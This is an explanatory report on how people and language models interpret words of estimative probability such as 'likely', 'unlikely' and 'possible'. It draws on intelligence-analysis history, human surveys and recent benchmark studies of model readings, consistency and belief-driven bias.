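# How language models reason with words such as "likely" and "probably", and how to test them with templated uncertain statements

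## What is a hedged statement, and what does it take to reason with one?

A hedged statement is a claim that includes a word or phrase for how probable it is, as in "It is likely that the train will be late" or "There is almost no chance that John went to the kitchen". The word or phrase that expresses the probability ("likely", "almost no chance") is a likelihood word. Researchers also call it a "word of estimative probability" (WEP), a term from American intelligence analysis. People use these words every day, mostly without a number in mind, and draw conclusions from them. The same words appear in the medical notes, forecasts and contracts that people paste into language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

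Here is a small case, close to one with which Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, introduce the subject:

> It is likely that A. It is impossible that B. Is it likely that A and B?

The answer is No, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, and B can't be. Reaching this answer takes three separate abilities. The first is interpreting likelihood words, here taking "likely" to mean somewhere around 70% and "impossible" to mean zero. The second is combining the probabilities of A and B given by the premises to get the probability of "A and B". The third is choosing a word for the result, so that a probability of zero is described as "impossible" and not as "likely", or even "unlikely".

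In this example the answer follows almost entirely from the zero. If the second sentence were "It is likely that B", all three abilities would matter. If "likely" means 70% and A and B are independent, then both hold with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the fitting phrase is "about even". Someone who answers "likely" may have read the word as 90%, skipped the multiplication, or reached 0.49 and then picked a bad word for it. A language model may instead have repeated a word from the premises. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these happened. A right answer can mislead too, since a model that says No to everything gets the original question right.

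*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) surveys related research on "verbalized uncertainty", which examines whether a model can assess its confidence in its own answers. In this report, the uncertainty is in the premises, so a model can be correct and fully confident that a conclusion is unlikely.

### Kent's table

The study of these words goes back to a misunderstanding that Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for CIA analysts. An intelligence estimate of March 1951 had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65:35 in favour of an attack, but the planners had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text, and their odds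 ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to match the words to numbers. They first gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, but dropped the scheme because the evidence rarely supported such fine distinctions and readers would not notice them. They then started from the numbers instead and allowed only five levels between impossibility and certainty.

| Kent's phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
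|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Other phrases counted as synonyms: "likely" and "we believe" for "probable", "highly likely" for "almost certain", and "unlikely" for "probably not". "Possible" had no number. Kent wanted to reserve it for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate, and he ruled out modifying it with words such as "serious".

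Even this careful scheme has a gap and an inconsistency. A 15% chance falls between two rows of the table, so it has no phrase. A note to readers explains "unlikely" as about one chance in four, but the table puts its synonym at 30%.

The table was two people's proposal for how analysts should write, but later papers sometimes describe it as more than that. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, write that Kent derived the numbers from surveys and that the CIA came to use them. Kent's own account is different. Some colleagues pasted the chart on their walls, others laughed at it, and a group he called the "poets" held that such precision was impossible in prose, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

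A footnote in the essay contains an early case of the combining problem. Analysts liked to write "we believe it likely that ...", which has two phrases that each mean 75%. Multiplying them gives about 56%, or odds worse than 3 to 2, when the writer meant 3 to 1. Kent thought the multiplication ridiculous and held that "likely" alone should express the odds. So before combining two likelihood phrases in a sentence, a reader has to consider that one of them may be only politeness.

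### The survey that serves as a dictionary

David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which appeared alongside Kent's essay, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers on what they understood by such words. Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers lay within 10 points of the most common one. Among analysts, "likely" passed, with 83% of answers within 10 points of the most common answer, 70. "Unlikely" also passed, with 80% of answers within 10 points of 20. "Possibly" failed with 53%, as did "serious possibility", the phrase that had caused Kent trouble, with 49%.

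Recent tests of language models take their numbers from a smaller, more casual survey. Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, who teaches computer science at the University of Illinois, asked contacts on social media to put a percentage on each of 17 phrases from an earlier study of NATO officers. He got 123 responses, mainly from undergraduates. The write-up, *Perception of Probability Words*, gives the survey's date as 2019, though several papers cite it as 2015. About 86% of the answers end in 0 or 5, so the typical values are coarse and several phrases share the same one. For example, "likely", "probable" and "probably" all have a median, or middle, answer of 70%.

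Three research groups have used these answers as their standard for what the phrases mean. Sileo and Moens treat each median as the fixed value of its phrase and take "certain" (100) and "impossible" (0) from Kent. In *QUITE*, Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2024) instead turn percentages into the nearest phrase. Tang and colleagues compare models' readings with all 123 responses.

That is a lot to base on 123 people's answers, but since 2026 it has been possible to check them against a larger survey. Adam Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, published the answers of more than 5,000 people to an online quiz with 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, computed medians and standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) from 5,174 of those people. The table compares seven phrases. The ± column comes from Sileo and Moens, who don't define it, but it looks like a standard deviation.

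| Phrase | Median, 123 people | Middle half of answers | ± | Median, 5,174 people | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 90–98 | 10.9 | 95 | 5.8 |
| Highly likely | 90 | 80–95 | 8.4 | 90 | 10.9 |
| Likely | 70 | 65–75 | 11.3 | 75 | 10.3 |
| About even | 50 | 50–50 | 4.9 | 50 | 3.7 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 10–30 | 15.0 | 20 | 11.3 |
| Highly unlikely | 5 | 5–10 | 17.3 | 5 | 12.4 |
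| Almost no chance | 2 | 1–5 | 17.0 | 2 | 6.0 |

Six of the seven medians from the small survey are identical in the larger one. The larger survey's respondents lean towards well-educated native speakers in Britain and the United States, so the agreement is little evidence about anyone else.

The spread of 17 points for "almost no chance" is odd, because half of the answers lie between 1 and 5. If the figure is a standard deviation, four or five people who read the phrase backwards and answered around 95 would be enough to produce it. For the phrases at the bottom of the scale, the range of the middle half of answers is therefore a better guide to ordinary disagreement than the ± figure. Respondents do disagree about "unlikely", which about a quarter put at 10 or below and about a quarter at 30 or above, and neither group is mistaken.

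"Likely" is the only phrase whose figure differs between the two surveys, at 70 in the smaller and 75 in the larger. If two unrelated facts are each "likely", the probability that both are true is 0.49 using the smaller survey's figure and 0.56 using the larger one's. The nearest phrase to 0.49 is "about even", while the nearest to 0.56 is "better than even", which has a median of 60 in both surveys. The correct answer on a test that accepts only the nearest phrase can therefore depend on which survey is used.

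People interpret some phrases so differently that the median answer isn't useful. In Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, people disagree most about "realistic possibility", which official British usage defines as a 40–50% chance. Thimons puts the middle 80% of answers between 25% and 80%. Members of Kent's board disagreed about as widely over "serious possibility" 75 years earlier.

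### What a test asks of a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given some opening words, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Testers can ask the model a question and read its answer, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to two alternative endings of a passage.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) includes an item in which the model reads that "Savir is probably going to be at the party" and must answer whether it is true that Savir might be there. The premise is the statement the model must take as given, and the conclusion, which some papers call the "hypothesis", is the statement it must judge. The gold answer is the one the testers count as correct. Here it is Yes, because whatever is probable is also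 possible. When the model picks from a list, each wrong option is a distractor.

Some gold answers depend on more assumptions than others. The one about Savir holds for any sensible reading of "probably" and "might", so a model that gets items like this wrong has made an error of logic. The answer "about even" for two likely facts depends on the dictionary and on the assumption that the facts are unrelated. A model that gives a different answer there may only be using a different meaning of "likely".

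Testers produce thousands of such items from templates, which are sentence frames with slots that a program fills. Sileo and Moens have one for each likelihood word, such as "it is likely that [FACT]" or "chances are slight that [FACT]". Hasan and colleagues get 14,320 questions from fifteen templates by varying the names, the activities and the wording of the question. The gold answer follows from the frame, so it is known in advance and stays the same when the name Savir is replaced with another. If a model's answer changes with the name, the name has influenced it when it should not have. Schrader and colleagues object that template text is much less varied than real writing, and a model that handles one frame may fail on a freer wording of the same thought.

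Results also depend on how the model was prepared for the task. In a zero-shot test, the model is given only the test item, with no worked examples and no earlier training on the task, so the score reflects what it had already learned. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task with their gold answers. Testers then try the model on items they held back. A high score after fine-tuning shows that the model can learn the task as the templates present it, which may include learning patterns in the templates that have little to do with probability.

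The facts in the slots are usually dull and invented, so that a model can't rely on general knowledge. If a model ignored the premise "It is unlikely that Paris is in France" and answered from what it already knew, a tester could not tell whether it had misread "unlikely" or rejected the premise. True-sounding premises are worse, because the model can get the right answer without using them at all. Sileo and Moens use the sentence "John went to the kitchen", taken from bAbI, an older collection of toy reading exercises. General knowledge can't establish where John went, so a model has to draw its conclusions about him from the hedged statements it is given.

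Wark had the same difficulty with human readers. Part of that questionnaire used sentences from real intelligence documents, and Wark changed the names of all the people and countries in them to prevent bias. But the sentences still referred to particular places (one described warming relations between Albania and Poland), and Wark warned that respondents might have answered from what they knew or thought about the subject.

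## Do models give likelihood words the same meaning as people do?

Models give likelihood words roughly the same meaning as people do. Recent models put the common words in the same order as people, though they tend to read most of them as a little more probable. In the widest comparison, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probabilities 11 expressions convey.

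The human data they use for comparison are older and broader than the 123-person survey behind most tests. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990), Mosteller and Youtz collected the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies, mainly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. They ran the survey of science writers themselves, and its archived data, *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (2006), cover 238 of the 637 people they approached. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought that giving the expressions official numerical values might work.

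Individuals' interpretations vary much more than group averages do. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019) surveyed 881 native speakers of Dutch for *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*. For most phrases, the answers covered a range of 30 to 40 points, and statisticians agreed with each other no more than other respondents did. Willems and colleagues concluded that a table translating words into numbers isn't feasible. A group average is still a stable target for a model, but a particular reader's interpretation may be far from it.

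### Nineteen models, eleven expressions

The expressions range from "impossible" to "certain", and the models range from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The first of two prompts gave the model one expression and asked for the probability that the event it described would happen, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The second prompt also asked for a reason of three or four sentences. Both prompts explained that 0 means the event will definitely not happen, 50 is a coin flip, and 100 means it definitely will, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials without this explanation. Petridis and colleagues ran each prompt ten times per expression and model, at each provider's default randomness setting.

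The models' average answers rank the expressions in the same order as people do. Their values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" are also close to the human ones, with almost no variation between models. This agreement is the least informative part of the result, because the prompt practically defines those three expressions when it explains 0, 50 and 100. People use "certain" more loosely, and Mosteller and Youtz put it at 95%. The models' averages for "certain" and "impossible" add up to 99.9, which suggests that the models took both words literally.

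Away from these fixed points, the models' numbers are mostly higher than people's. The body of the paper by Petridis and colleagues shows a statistically significant upward shift for both positive words such as "likely" and negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", although the abstract reports "a systematic upward bias for negative expressions". The evidence that the shift is larger for negative words is thin. The difference averages 2.1 points across the 19 models (p = 0.05), but the median is only 0.9, so a few models account for much of it. It was no longer significant when the models also had to give reasons, and Petridis and colleagues call it "suggestive rather than established".

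They worry that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will underestimate the risk if the model's number for the word is higher than the patient's. That concern is fair, but a gap of a few points between models and people is small compared with the disagreement among people. In the 2026 survey of 5,174 people, the middle 80% of answers for "unlikely" ranged from 5 to 30, according to Thimons's figures.

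Asking for a reason usually made a model's ten answers more alike. It did not remove the upward shift, and it moved some small models, such as Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, further from people on "possible" and "probable". It also led to odd failures in two models. For "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano sometimes answered nearly zero, sometimes answered 50 for lack of context, and at least once reversed the scale and answered 90. For "almost certain", GPT-OSS-20B estimated the probability that anyone would naturally type the prompt, including its nested quotation marks, and answered 1. A tester who kept only the numbers would mistake this for a misunderstanding of "almost certain".

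### The ambiguity of "possible"

The models and people differ most on "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The values also vary more from model to model for this word than for any other.

However, the average of 37 is a poor description of what people mean by "possible". Mosteller and Youtz singled it out as a word with distinctly different meanings for different people. Willems and colleagues explain that some respondents took it literally, as covering anything from 0 to 100%, while others took it as "barely possible" and thought of rare events. Petridis and colleagues describe the human answers as splitting between near zero and near fifty. If a quarter of a group answered 0 and the rest answered 50, the average would be 37.5, even though nobody gave that answer. A model that answers 50 would match one of these two clusters of human answers but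 still be 13 points off the human average.

Even so, the models do seem to rate "possible" somewhat higher than people do. The 2026 survey didn't include "possible", but in it "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" each had a median of 40 and a mean between 39 and 42. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studied the hedges that models attach to their own answers, also found that models treat "possible" as less uncertain than people do. The Dutch answers suggest otherwise, since they peak around 50 for the Dutch equivalent of "possible".

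An answer of 50 for "possible" may reflect how the model interprets the word, or it may be a default when the model has no estimate. The prompt gives 50 as the value of a coin flip, and GPT-5.4 nano defaulted to it even for "impossible". Some larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave almost constant answers for nearly every other word but varied widely on "possible" once they had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues suspect that the explanations bring out different interpretations of the word, though they did not test whether the answers form two clusters. Kent did not assign a number to "possible", and a test that needs a single correct number should probably leave the word out.

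### Do "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 100?

Petridis and colleagues also checked how each word relates to its opposite. They add the average number for a word to the average for its opposite and subtract 100:

D = mean(word) + mean(opposite) − 100

If "likely" averages 80 and "unlikely" averages 20, D is zero and the two words are equally far from 50. A negative D means that the two averages add up to less than 100. The last column below gives D for the averages that Thimons computed from the 2026 survey, which used "highly" instead of "very".

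| Pair | 19 models | Mosteller and Youtz norms | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.1 | −2 | not asked |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.3 | −7 | −5.5 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.8 | −16 | −15.2 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.3 | −15 | −8.4 |

Mosteller and Youtz's rule of thumb, that adding "very" or a negation such as "un-" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, explains the human column surprisingly well. If "likely" is at 70, it is 30 points below 100, so "unlikely" should be 15 points above zero. The pair adds up to 85, which gives a D of −15. Halving again puts "very likely" at 85 and "very unlikely" at 7.5, for a D of −7.5. People therefore treat "unlikely" as a stronger word than "likely", whereas the models place the two more symmetrically.

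"Likely" and "unlikely" are not complementary outcomes, because an event such as a coin landing heads can be neither. Someone who puts the words at 70% and 15% has therefore made no mistake, though it would be a mistake to give rain a 70% chance and no rain a 15% chance. This makes the human shortfall different from the bias to which Petridis and colleagues compare it, in which people's probabilities for complementary outcomes fail to add up to 100%. A D close to zero shows that a model uses the words symmetrically, which is a failure if the aim is to read them as people do.

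Part of the difference between models and people may come from the age of the norms, a limitation that Petridis and colleagues acknowledge. Against the 2026 survey, the difference in the sum for "likely" and "unlikely" shrinks from about 11 points to about 4, or 2 points per word. For "probable" and "improbable" it hardly changes. In the other studies that Willems and colleagues list, the sum for "likely" and "unlikely" ranges from 80 to 91, and for their own Dutch respondents it is 91. The models' sum of 95.7 is higher than all of these, so the direction of the difference seems reliable even if its size depends on which people are surveyed.

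### From a number to a word and back

A model can agree with people on average and still use its own words inconsistently. Petridis and colleagues tested for this consistency with a round trip. They gave a model a number, such as 43, and asked for the word or short phrase that best described that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If the phrase was "about even" and the model answered 50, the error was 7 points. They drew 30 numbers at random and repeated each round trip five times, for a total of 150 trips per model.

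An average error is hard to judge without a baseline. The baseline to beat is 25 points, the average error of a model that ignores the question and always answers 50. Random answers would give an average error of about 33 points, which is too easy to beat.

Even a perfectly consistent model can't reach an average distance of zero if it has only a few numbers to choose from. With k evenly spaced numbers, each covers a stretch of the scale 100/k points wide, and points in that stretch are on average a quarter of its width, or 25/k points, from its middle. The lowest possible average distance is therefore 5 points with five numbers and 2.5 with ten.

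Petridis and colleagues also shuffled each model's returned numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled error was as low as the real one. If many shuffles have an error that low, the returned numbers have no detectable connection with the starting ones. The table gives the share of shuffles with an error that low for 11 of the 19 models.

| Model | Distinct numbers returned (k) | Floor (25/k) | Average error | Share of shuffles as good |
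|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | under 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.5 | 4.6 | under 0.0001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | under 0.0001 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | under 0.0001 |
| Gemma4 26B | 17 | 1.5 | 7.6 | under 0.0001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 | under 0.0001 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 | under 0.0001 |
| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 | 0.0001 |
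| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 | under 0.0001 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 | 0.10 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 | 0.009 |

The last four models in the table did worse than always answering 50. Only Mistral-7B's answers are indistinguishable from chance under every correction for testing 19 models at once. Llama3-8B's answers differ significantly from chance under one correction but not under a stricter one. The paper's discussion again goes further than its results when it refers to "a small subset" of models at chance level.

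GPT-5.4 nano can do worse than a constant answer even though its answers are clearly related to its input. Occasional reversals of the scale would have this effect. A model that turns 95 into "almost certain" and then reads "almost certain" as 5 is off by 90 points, and a few such errors outweigh many accurate answers. Petridis and colleagues trace this model's failure to the step from word to number, and consider the failure consistent with the reversals in the model's explanations. People also reverse the scale. Kucharski removes extreme outliers before analysing the 2026 survey, partly to exclude respondents who took "highly unlikely" for "highly likely".

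The thresholds are less exact than they look in the table. With only 30 starting numbers, always answering 50 would typically give an error two or three points away from 25, and the four worst models are no further from 25 than that. The floor is also inexact, because it depends on how many distinct numbers a model returned, and erratic answers raise that count. Gemma4 8B returned 20 distinct numbers and GPT-5.4 only 9. The larger count is little evidence that Gemma has a richer vocabulary, because it often chose a different phrase when given the same starting number again, and its choice of words was the least stable of all 19 models.

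The differences between large and small models are too big for these doubts to matter. Within the GPT-5 family, the error rises from 4.6 for GPT-5 to 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano, and the smaller Gemma model has nearly three times the error of the larger one. There is no human figure to compare with these. Kucharski's quiz includes a similar check for conflicts between the phrase a person picks as more probable and the numbers they give. A human round trip would be easy to add to such a survey.

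### Earlier results in English and Chinese

Two years earlier, Tang and colleagues had compared people with five models that are now outdated. These were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama 2 models and ERNIE-4.0, which Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text. They put the 17 phrases from the 123-person survey into short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked each model for the probability of the event. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's for 11 phrases, and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median was 15 points away from the human one for "likely", and 10 points away for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". Both models' answers agreed with people's for "about even", and GPT-4's also did for "almost certain" and "highly likely". Although GPT-3.5 was the weaker model, its answers were generally closer to people's than GPT-4's were.

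The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*, with the same generation of models. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from the researchers' own institute, reports that 13 of the 17 phrases differed. In the popular account *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) gives the example of a model that means 80% by "likely" while a human reader assumes 65%. The 15-point gap matches the preprint, but 65% is below the human median in both the 123-person survey and the larger 2026 survey.

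These gaps may also partly reflect a difference in tasks. The survey respondents put numbers on phrases, while the models saw each phrase in a sentence and had to give their own estimate of how likely the event was, so the event itself could affect the answer. The spreads of answers aren't comparable either, because the human spread shows how 123 people differ, while a model's spread shows how its answers vary across 15 sentences.

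The effect of gendered roles is doubtful for a similar reason. With "he" or "she" as the subject, the GPT models' answers varied less, and for some phrases they were all the same number. Kejriwal says this happened when a prompt changed from "he" to "she", but the preprint shows almost no difference between the two pronouns. Ballon reports that the presence of a gendered pronoun mattered, not which one it was. The preprint's design doesn't establish that either, because all the gendered sentences are about personal habits, such as taking the bus to work or reading before bed, while the neutral ones are about film festivals, airfields and theories. The habits may have made the answers uniform. Running the same sentences with "they" would test this.

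When the prompts were in Chinese, the medians of both GPT models shifted by 10 points for "highly likely", and for "we doubt" they shifted by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. The shifts for "we doubt" look like a translation problem, because the common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, also means "suspect", and "we suspect that it will rain" predicts rain. ERNIE's answer for "we doubt" was also 40 points from the human one, by far its largest difference. Tang and colleagues had no Chinese respondents, so they compared ERNIE's Chinese answers with those of people surveyed in English. Willems and colleagues cite research in which Chinese readers gave translated climate-report phrases different average values from those that British readers gave the English originals, and disagreed more among themselves. A model whose answers change between languages may therefore be reflecting differences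 between human readers.

In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 to turn statistics into words. In one item, GPT-4 is given the heights of 20 specimens and has to choose how probable it is that another specimen from the same population measures below 99. The options are "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" and "almost certainly not". Twelve of the 20 heights (60%) are below 99, so the gold answer is "maybe", which covers 41% to 61% in this test. If 13 of the 20 heights had been below 99, the gold answer would have been "likely".

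Tang and colleagues scored 360 such items in four ways. The first score compares the chosen word with the actual proportion. The second requires opposite answers to opposite questions, so "likely" for "below 99" must go with "unlikely" for "above 99". The other two measure whether the words move in the right direction as the interval grows or shrinks. The simpler of these allows the same word throughout, while the stricter one requires the word to change when the proportion calls for it. GPT-4 beat random guessing on all four scores. It was nearly perfect on the simpler direction score, but only because it often repeated one word for the whole series, and it did much worse on the stricter one. Telling the model to work out the probability before answering improved only the first score.

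Two of these scores contradict each other on the item above. Eight of the 20 heights (40%) are over 99, and the test's range for "unlikely" goes up to 41%, so the gold answers are "unlikely" for "above 99" and "maybe" for "below 99". But the check on opposite questions accepts "maybe" only with "maybe", so it would mark this pair wrong. The range for "maybe" is also questionable because the word isn't among the 17 surveyed phrases. For the similar phrase "might happen", the middle 80% of answers in the 2026 survey run from 15 to 60.

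### From the right number to the right conclusion

The meaning a model gives a likelihood word affects which conclusions follow from it. A model that takes "likely" to mean 90% can combine two likely facts correctly and still miss the gold answer, "about even". A model that interprets "likely" as people do may also answer incorrectly if it only copies the word from the premises instead of combining them.

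Some inferences depend only on how the words rank by likelihood, and the models mostly rank them correctly. Others depend on the range of probabilities a word covers, which a single number may not show. A model that puts "possible" at 51% may be treating it as "about half", or as any chance above zero and giving a midpoint because the prompt required one number. The inference from "probably" to "might" needs the second reading, because under the first, something with a 90% chance would not count as possible.

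Asking for a number can also unintentionally require an inference. In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (2024), GPT-4 gave "low risk" a probability of 10% when the phrase described a headache as a side effect, and 85% when the question was whether investments would rise in value. The 85% reflects an inference rather than a different meaning of "low", because the phrase was about the chance of a loss and the question was about a gain. GPT-4 treated a low risk of loss as a high chance of gain, although an investment's value can also stay the same.

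## Does the fact inside the statement change how the hedge is read?

The fact changes the reading for both people and models, but in tests from 2024 it changed the models' readings much more. Suppose Tara says it is unlikely that Mercury is the nearest planet to the Sun. Tara is wrong, but a reader asked how probable Tara thinks it is should still answer about 20%. The answer should be the same if Tara says this about Mars, where the doubt is justified. A reader who answers 35% for Mercury and 10% for Mars has let their own knowledge affect their estimate of what Tara thinks. Psychologists call the ability to keep the two apart "theory of mind".

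### The same hedge on true and false facts

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested this ability with the frame "[Speaker] believes it is [uncertainty expression] that [statement]". The speaker is an arbitrary first name, and the 14 uncertainty expressions range from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". The task is to estimate how probable the speaker thinks the statement is, in multiples of 5 from 0 to 100.

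Sixty of the statements are unverifiable, such as "her boss owns a blue car", so a reader can judge how likely they are only from the hedge. Another 60 come from 30 easy trivia questions, each used to make a true statement with the right answer and a false one with a wrong answer. To check that models could tell the true statements from the false ones, Belem and colleagues asked four of them directly. GPT-4 judged all 30 true statements and 28 of the 30 false ones correctly, while Gemini recognised only 25 of the false ones. Here, a model's "belief" means its answer to that direct question.

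The human participants were native English speakers in the United States. In the first group, 94 people rated unverifiable statements, and each gave two answers per likelihood word, for a total of 188 per word. A second group of 89 people rated the true and false statements.

An answer's score is the percentage of the first group's 188 answers that match it exactly. For "almost certain", 60.6% of people gave the same number, so a model that gives that number scores 60.6. People agree much less about "possible", where no model averaged more than 15.4. Always giving the most common answer for each word would score 27.6 on average over the 14 words.

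| Reader | Score, unverifiable facts | Score, true and false facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 25.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6 | 18.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.8 | 18.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Average person | 17.6 | 16.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 8.1 | 5.3 |

On unverifiable facts, seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the average person, and Belem and colleagues describe these seven as reading the words as humans do. The score rewards typical answers, so a higher score doesn't mean that a model reads the words better than people do. Suppose half of a group answers 20, a quarter 10 and a quarter 30. The average member scores 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5%, while a model that always answers 20 scores 50%. GPT-4 gave nearly the same number every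 time it saw a given word, whereas the middle half of people's answers covered 15 points on average.

All ten models scored lower on the true and false facts, by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 for people. Only four of the seven models that had beaten the average person still did so.

Belem and colleagues also checked which direction the answers moved, which the drop alone doesn't show. They found that in the six models that agreed best with people, the average answer was 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones. They describe the difference in people's answers as much smaller, but show it only in a chart and give no number.

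The gap depends heavily on the word. It was 5.7 points for "uncertain" but 49.5 for "possible". Take these two sentences, built from one of the trivia questions:

> Tara believes it is possible that the nearest planet to the Sun is Mercury.
>
> Tara believes it is possible that the nearest planet to the Sun is Mars.

The paper reports the 49.5-point gap but not the two averages behind it. The gap is about the distance between "likely" (70) and "unlikely" (20) in the 123-person survey. So if a model's answer for Mercury fit "likely", its answer for Mars would fit "unlikely", even though Tara used the same word both times.

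A simple formula makes the gaps easier to compare. Suppose a model's answer is a mixture of the number it gives the word, h, and its own belief about the fact, b, with a weight w on the belief:

answer = (1 − w) × h + w × b

If b is 100 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, the gap between the two answers is 100 × w. A gap of 7 points means the model's own belief has a weight of 7%, and a gap of 49.5 points means a weight of about 50%. If both published figures are averages over the same models and words, "possible" alone accounts for about half of the overall gap, and the other 13 words have an average gap of less than 4 points.

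The formula also shows how pooling true and false facts can hide the problem. The pooled average is (1 − w) × h + 50 × w, which stays close to h for words near the middle of the scale. GPT-4's pooled averages were slightly closer to people's on the true and false facts (3.8 points away) than on the unverifiable ones (4.6 points away), even though its individual answers matched people's less often.

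The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. On 400 more statements, taken from school science questions, the gap ranged from 5.9 points for OLMo 7B to 17.3 for Llama 3 70B, and only Gemma 2B showed no significant difference on average. In an appendix, Belem and colleagues describe these gaps as smaller than the original ones, which is hard to reconcile with an original average of 7.0. When they weighted all of a model's possible answers by probability, instead of taking only the most probable one, the gap was 11 to 12 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and 28 for GPT-3.5.

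The two worked examples shown before each question could have encouraged the shift. In the test with true and false facts, one example paired "impossible" with a false statement (the Sun orbits the Earth) and the other paired "certain" with a true one (all metals can conduct electricity). A model could get both right by judging the fact and ignoring the hedge. When Belem and colleagues tried other pairings on three OpenAI models, the answers hardly changed, so the examples are probably not the cause.

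### When context should change the reading

People's readings also depend on the fact, often for good reason. Wallsten and colleagues (1986), in work surveyed by Ulmer and colleagues, found that people give the same likelihood word a higher probability when the event is common. This makes sense if the speaker also knows the base rate, meaning how often such events happen. A forecaster who calls snow "likely" in Oslo in January probably has a higher number in mind than one who calls it "likely" in Rome.

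The severity of the outcome also affects how people read a hedge. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) found that people read "possible" as more probable when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. The likely reason is that speakers soften bad news out of tact, so a listener who hears that deafness is "possible" may suspect that the doctor thinks it is probable. This listener is still inferring what the speaker believes. Raising the number only because deafness is frightening would be an error.

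*Assertion and Belief*, a paper on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it", has a formula for this kind of inference. In *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a listener who hears a message M weighs each state s that the speaker might be in:

L(s | M) ∝ P(s) × S(M | s)

P(s) is how plausible the state was beforehand, and S(M | s) is the probability that a speaker in that state would say M. For a hedged statement, s can be the probability the speaker has in mind.

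For example, suppose Tara privately puts the chance that a statement is true at either 20% or 60%. Tara would be equally ready to say "possible" in both cases, but would say "likely" half the time at 60% and only 2% of the time at 20%. A listener might start with a 75% chance that Tara's estimate is 20% if few people believe the statement, or a 25% chance if most people do.

| Tara's word | Listener's average, few believe it | Listener's average, most believe it | Shift |
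|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Likely | 56 | 59 | 4 |

"Possible" gives the listener little information about Tara's estimate, so the answer depends on the listener's expectations. Those expectations hardly matter with "likely", because it almost rules out the low estimate. The models' results follow the same pattern, with a huge gap for "possible" and small gaps for most other words.

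Some of the models' shift could therefore be sensible. Most adults know that Mercury is the nearest planet, so even a listener who has never met Tara can expect her to be more confident about Mercury than about Mars. The best argument against excusing the whole shift this way is that people moved much less when they answered the same question about the same statements, with the same expectations available to them. Expectations also can't justify every reading. If a speaker would never say M in state s, then S(M | s) is zero and the listener has to rule out s, however plausible it was beforehand. For example, a listener can't read "almost certain" as 10%, even in a statement about Mars, because a speaker who thought the probability was 10% wouldn't say it.

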